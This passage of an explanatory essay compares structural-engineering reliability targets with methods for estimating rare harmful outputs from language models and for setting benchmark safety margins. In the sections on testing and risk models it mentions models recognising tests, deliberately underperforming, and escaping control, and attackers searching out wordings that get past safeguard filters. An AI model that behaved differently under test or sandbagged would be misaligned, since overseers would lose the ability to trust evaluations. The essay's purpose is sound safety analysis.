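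To check the forecasts, they used a Claude model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that counted answers containing a key piece of information, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

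Angell and colleagues estimate the failure probability for a single query from fewer answers. They alter the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. To correct for this, they weight each harmful answer by how likely the real model is to give it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose that 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that each is 1,000 times as likely there as in the real model. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, and the estimate is 0.1 / 500, or 1 in 5,000. With 500 answers from the real model, the testers would have had a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

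This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Direct sampling also found harmful answers that checking one answer per query missed. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when researchers took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per query, at least one was harmful for 74% of the queries.

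Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use a model's safety training to find its rare failures. They compare the model before and after that training, then push its probabilities in the direction opposite to the training's effect until failures become common. In their main example, a model should compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand ordinary trials usually produce no failures either before or after the training, so they can't show whether the training helped. In the amplified version, 124 of 1,024 trials failed. The researchers calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with amplification and extrapolate back to the real model's rate.

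Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. This accuracy is respectable by structural standards, since the JCSS's limit on approximate calculations allows a factor of about 2.5 at a target reliability index of 4.2. But the tests covered one small model and short pieces of code, and one estimate was about an eighth of the true rate. The method also needs the model's full output probabilities before and after training, which outsiders can get only for open models.

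For still rarer events, researchers can break one small probability into a product of several larger ones. A one-in-a-million event might require six successive steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. Liu and colleagues apply this idea to half-written answers, making extra copies of those that seem likely to end harmfully and dropping some of the others. They adjust the weights so that the estimate is right on average.

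*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested several methods of estimating probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, using very small models with one to four layers. Methods that searched for inputs that produce the rare event often found none, so they returned an estimate of zero. Another method consistently overestimated the probabilities of the rarest events, while Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased but more scattered. Their method scored better than the overestimating one when errors in both directions counted about equally, but worse when underestimates carried a heavy penalty, as they probably should in a safety code. The reference values were also uncertain, because they came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion event would occur about four times.

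### What the estimates assume about users and tests

All these estimates depend on which inputs the researchers choose. Angell and colleagues asked another AI model to reword 309 harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For Llama-3.1-8B, a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of a harmful answer, but the worst of its 25 rewordings had a 28% chance. Rewording the question therefore raised the probability about two-million-fold, while an engineer who assumes the wrong distribution for snow may misjudge the failure probability by a factor of ten.

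A forecast for real use therefore needs a probability model of what people will ask. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst risk among 70% of their reworded queries from the other 30% with some success, but they divided the queries at random, so both groups came from the same source. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that the queries in use resemble those in the test, and did not study attackers who adapt. Nobody has a standard distribution of user requests comparable to the JCSS's distributions for steel and timber. A company could build one from its own records, but it would go out of date as soon as people found new uses for the model.

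Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Engineers don't have this problem, because a steel sample breaks at the same load in a laboratory as in a building. If a model recognised nine tests in ten and never failed in those, testers would need 3 million clean trials instead of 300,000 to support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If it recognised every test, no number of clean trials would be enough. Testers usually don't know how often a model recognises a test, so they can't correct for it with a simple multiplier.

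### Why copies of one model fail together

Suppose a country has 1,000 halls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing in a given year. On average one hall collapses a year, and the chance of ten or more collapses in a year is about 1 in 9 million. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model share a flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing all of them to fail. The average is still one failure a year, but in any given year the flaw causes either no failures or 1,000.

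Copies of a model share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so every copy has the same probability of producing a harmful answer given the same input and settings. If an attacker finds a wording that works 28% of the time, ten tries on any copy have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. A faulty update can also reach every user within hours. Running more copies during testing only repeats trials on the same model, whereas testing more beams shows how beams differ.

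Buildings also share some weaknesses. An error in a snow map affects every roof in the region, and high-alumina cement weakened many structures before engineers understood the problem. But sites, materials and builders vary, so the weakest structures tend to fail first, which alerts the owners of the rest. Automated vehicles are in between. A fleet shares its software, but a rare flaw usually causes a crash only when one vehicle meets a particular situation, so the manufacturer may have time to react after the first crash.

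A company can correct or withdraw every copy of shared software it hosts almost immediately, but nobody can strengthen a million beams that quickly. This advantage disappears if people have downloaded the model, because the company can't recall their copies.

### Experience, change and the worst case

Structural targets reflect decades of experience with buildings, most of which have not collapsed, and a target for automated vehicles can draw on the record of human driving. For the most serious risks from general-purpose models, the record is short and contains few incidents. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on their frequency, but this limit is weak. If the annual probability of an attack were constant, ten years without one would show with 95% confidence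 only that it was below about 26%.

The record also goes out of date faster. Structural engineers worry that climate change will make 50-year-old weather data misleading, but a language model's environment can change within months as users connect it to new tools. An automated vehicle's environment changes more slowly, and the manufacturer can restrict the vehicle to roads it has tested.

Finally, apart from indirect losses, a collapse or a crash can harm only the people in or near it, so a committee can assign it to a consequence class. Nobody knows the upper limit on the harm from a model that helps to start an epidemic or escapes human control. A structural engineer in that position would have no standard target to apply, because the JCSS sets none for extreme consequences.

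### Risk models from benchmarks and expert judgement

Where testers cannot observe the harm itself, they can estimate the steps that lead to it. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, have developed a method for this and applied it to cyberattacks. Their models multiply four quantities:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per successful attack.

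Suppose that 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year. An attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 60%, 25% and 50%, and each successful attack does $2 million in damage. The groups would succeed 15 times a year on average and do $30 million in damage. If an AI model raises the second step's success probability from 25% to 35%, the expected damage rises to $42 million a year.

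The researchers first estimate the risk without AI, then use benchmark scores to judge how much an AI model changes each quantity in that estimate. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer draws values from these ranges many times to estimate probabilities, such as a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds a given sum. The companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), has nine detailed risk models of this kind. It finds that AI makes attacks faster and more effective, and lets attackers reach more targets.

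An earlier pilot study shows how uncertain the link between a benchmark result and a probability can be. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help. The experts answered for each of five hacking exercises, assuming it was the hardest one the model could solve. The fastest human teams had taken from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to complete the exercises. Seven experts completed the task, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding the question.

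The experts raised the estimated chance of success from 25% without AI to 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. They worked in two groups, which disagreed about what the exercises showed. One group thought a model able to solve the hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought real malware development was much messier than an isolated exercise, so the model would help only a little. More benchmark data wouldn't settle this, and the researchers recommend tests that more closely resemble real attacks.

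A range of 40–65% seems manageable for one step, but if five steps were each uncertain by the same ratio and all the errors went in the same direction, the final estimate would vary about 11-fold. This can easily happen. Murray, Barrett and colleagues warn that if testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. They expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others.

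They also acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk when rare attacks do extreme damage, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average. The method treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as independent, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. The scenarios are detailed enough to estimate but don't add up to a total risk, and they favour kinds of attack that have happened before. The predictions are hard to compare with real attacks because models and criminals' methods both keep changing.

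### A partial factor for capability thresholds

This doesn't rule out a simpler use of the structural method. Structural targets also began as rough, conventional numbers, and the JCSS called its Probabilistic Model Code a "first attempt" that it expected to revise repeatedly. Engineers could use the targets because they were tied to quantities a designer could measure. A benchmark score is also measurable, so a company could calculate a safety margin for it much as a committee calculates a partial factor.

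Suppose experts believe that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50 on some benchmark, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Suppose also that tests understate a model's real ability by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6. If both uncertainties follow normal distributions and are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(8² + 6²) = 10. A company that wants at most a 5% chance of having passed the danger level needs a β of 1.65, and must act when the measured score reaches

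50 − 5 − 1.65 × 10 = 28.5.

Two groups can divide the work, as the committees for steel and snow do. The sensitivity factors are 8/10 = 0.8 for the danger level and 6/10 = 0.6 for the tests. The experts on dangerous uses would lower the danger level to 50 − 0.8 × 1.65 × 8 = 39.4. The testers would add 5 + 0.6 × 1.65 × 6 = 10.9 points to each measured score. A model would need stronger safeguards once its adjusted score reached 39.4, which again corresponds to a measured score of 28.5.

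Some of these inputs could come from data. The Code of Practice requires a safety margin but gives no formula for it, and according to Ziosi and colleagues, companies often leave it out. For many models, a company could compare the score before release with the best score anyone later got from the same model, and use the results to set the margin instead of guessing. Outsiders could also see which assumption was responsible for a small margin.

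Experts would still have to judge the danger level, and the calculation would be worthless if they were badly wrong. The 5% is the chance that the model has passed the danger level, not the chance that anyone gets hurt. A much stricter target, such as a β of 3.0, would be hard to use. It would lower the limit to a score of 15, which might require expensive safeguards for models that are almost certainly harmless, and the limit would depend on the tails of distributions that nobody has measured.

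### False precision, adversaries and rapid change

A calculated margin can give people too much confidence. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. A single danger may also involve several interacting scenarios that one number can't capture. β has these problems too, to some extent, but structural engineers can compare their results with a long record of collapses. If an AI company reports a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and none happens for five years, the true probability could still be much higher. Even at 1 in 10 per year, there would be a 59% chance of five years without a catastrophe.

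Adversaries are a more fundamental problem, because partial factors cover random variation. If a factor makes a beam strong enough for all but one load in 256, wind will exceed the beam's strength only by chance. But if a safeguard fails on one wording in 256, an attacker will search for that wording and may need only an afternoon to find it. Repeated attacks by skilled testers can give a more realistic failure rate than random queries, but only for the methods those testers know.

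Calibration also takes time. American load factors stayed essentially the same for two decades after 1982, so engineers could learn whether they worked. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and a margin based on one generation's testing errors may not suit the next. For example, if new training methods make models better at recognising when they are being tested, the old data will understate the testing error in the new models.

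These objections are weaker for narrow systems. A robotaxi company can define a failure, restrict the operating area, use human drivers as a benchmark, and count crashes as its fleet grows. Regulators could start with a cautious limit on the number of vehicles and raise it as the fleet accumulates failure-free hours. Other road users may behave badly around the vehicles, but few look for ways to cause a fatal crash.

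For a general-purpose model, the method is more promising for individual safeguards than for the model as a whole. A filter that blocks requests for weapons instructions has a defined task, and its failures can be counted per attempt. Testers can support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 3,000 attacks that all fail, provided they keep adding new methods of attack and restart the count when the filter changes. The result can replace one guess in a larger risk model. Analysts would still have to judge how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and how much damage they could do, so the probability of a catastrophe would be far less certain than the filter's failure rate.
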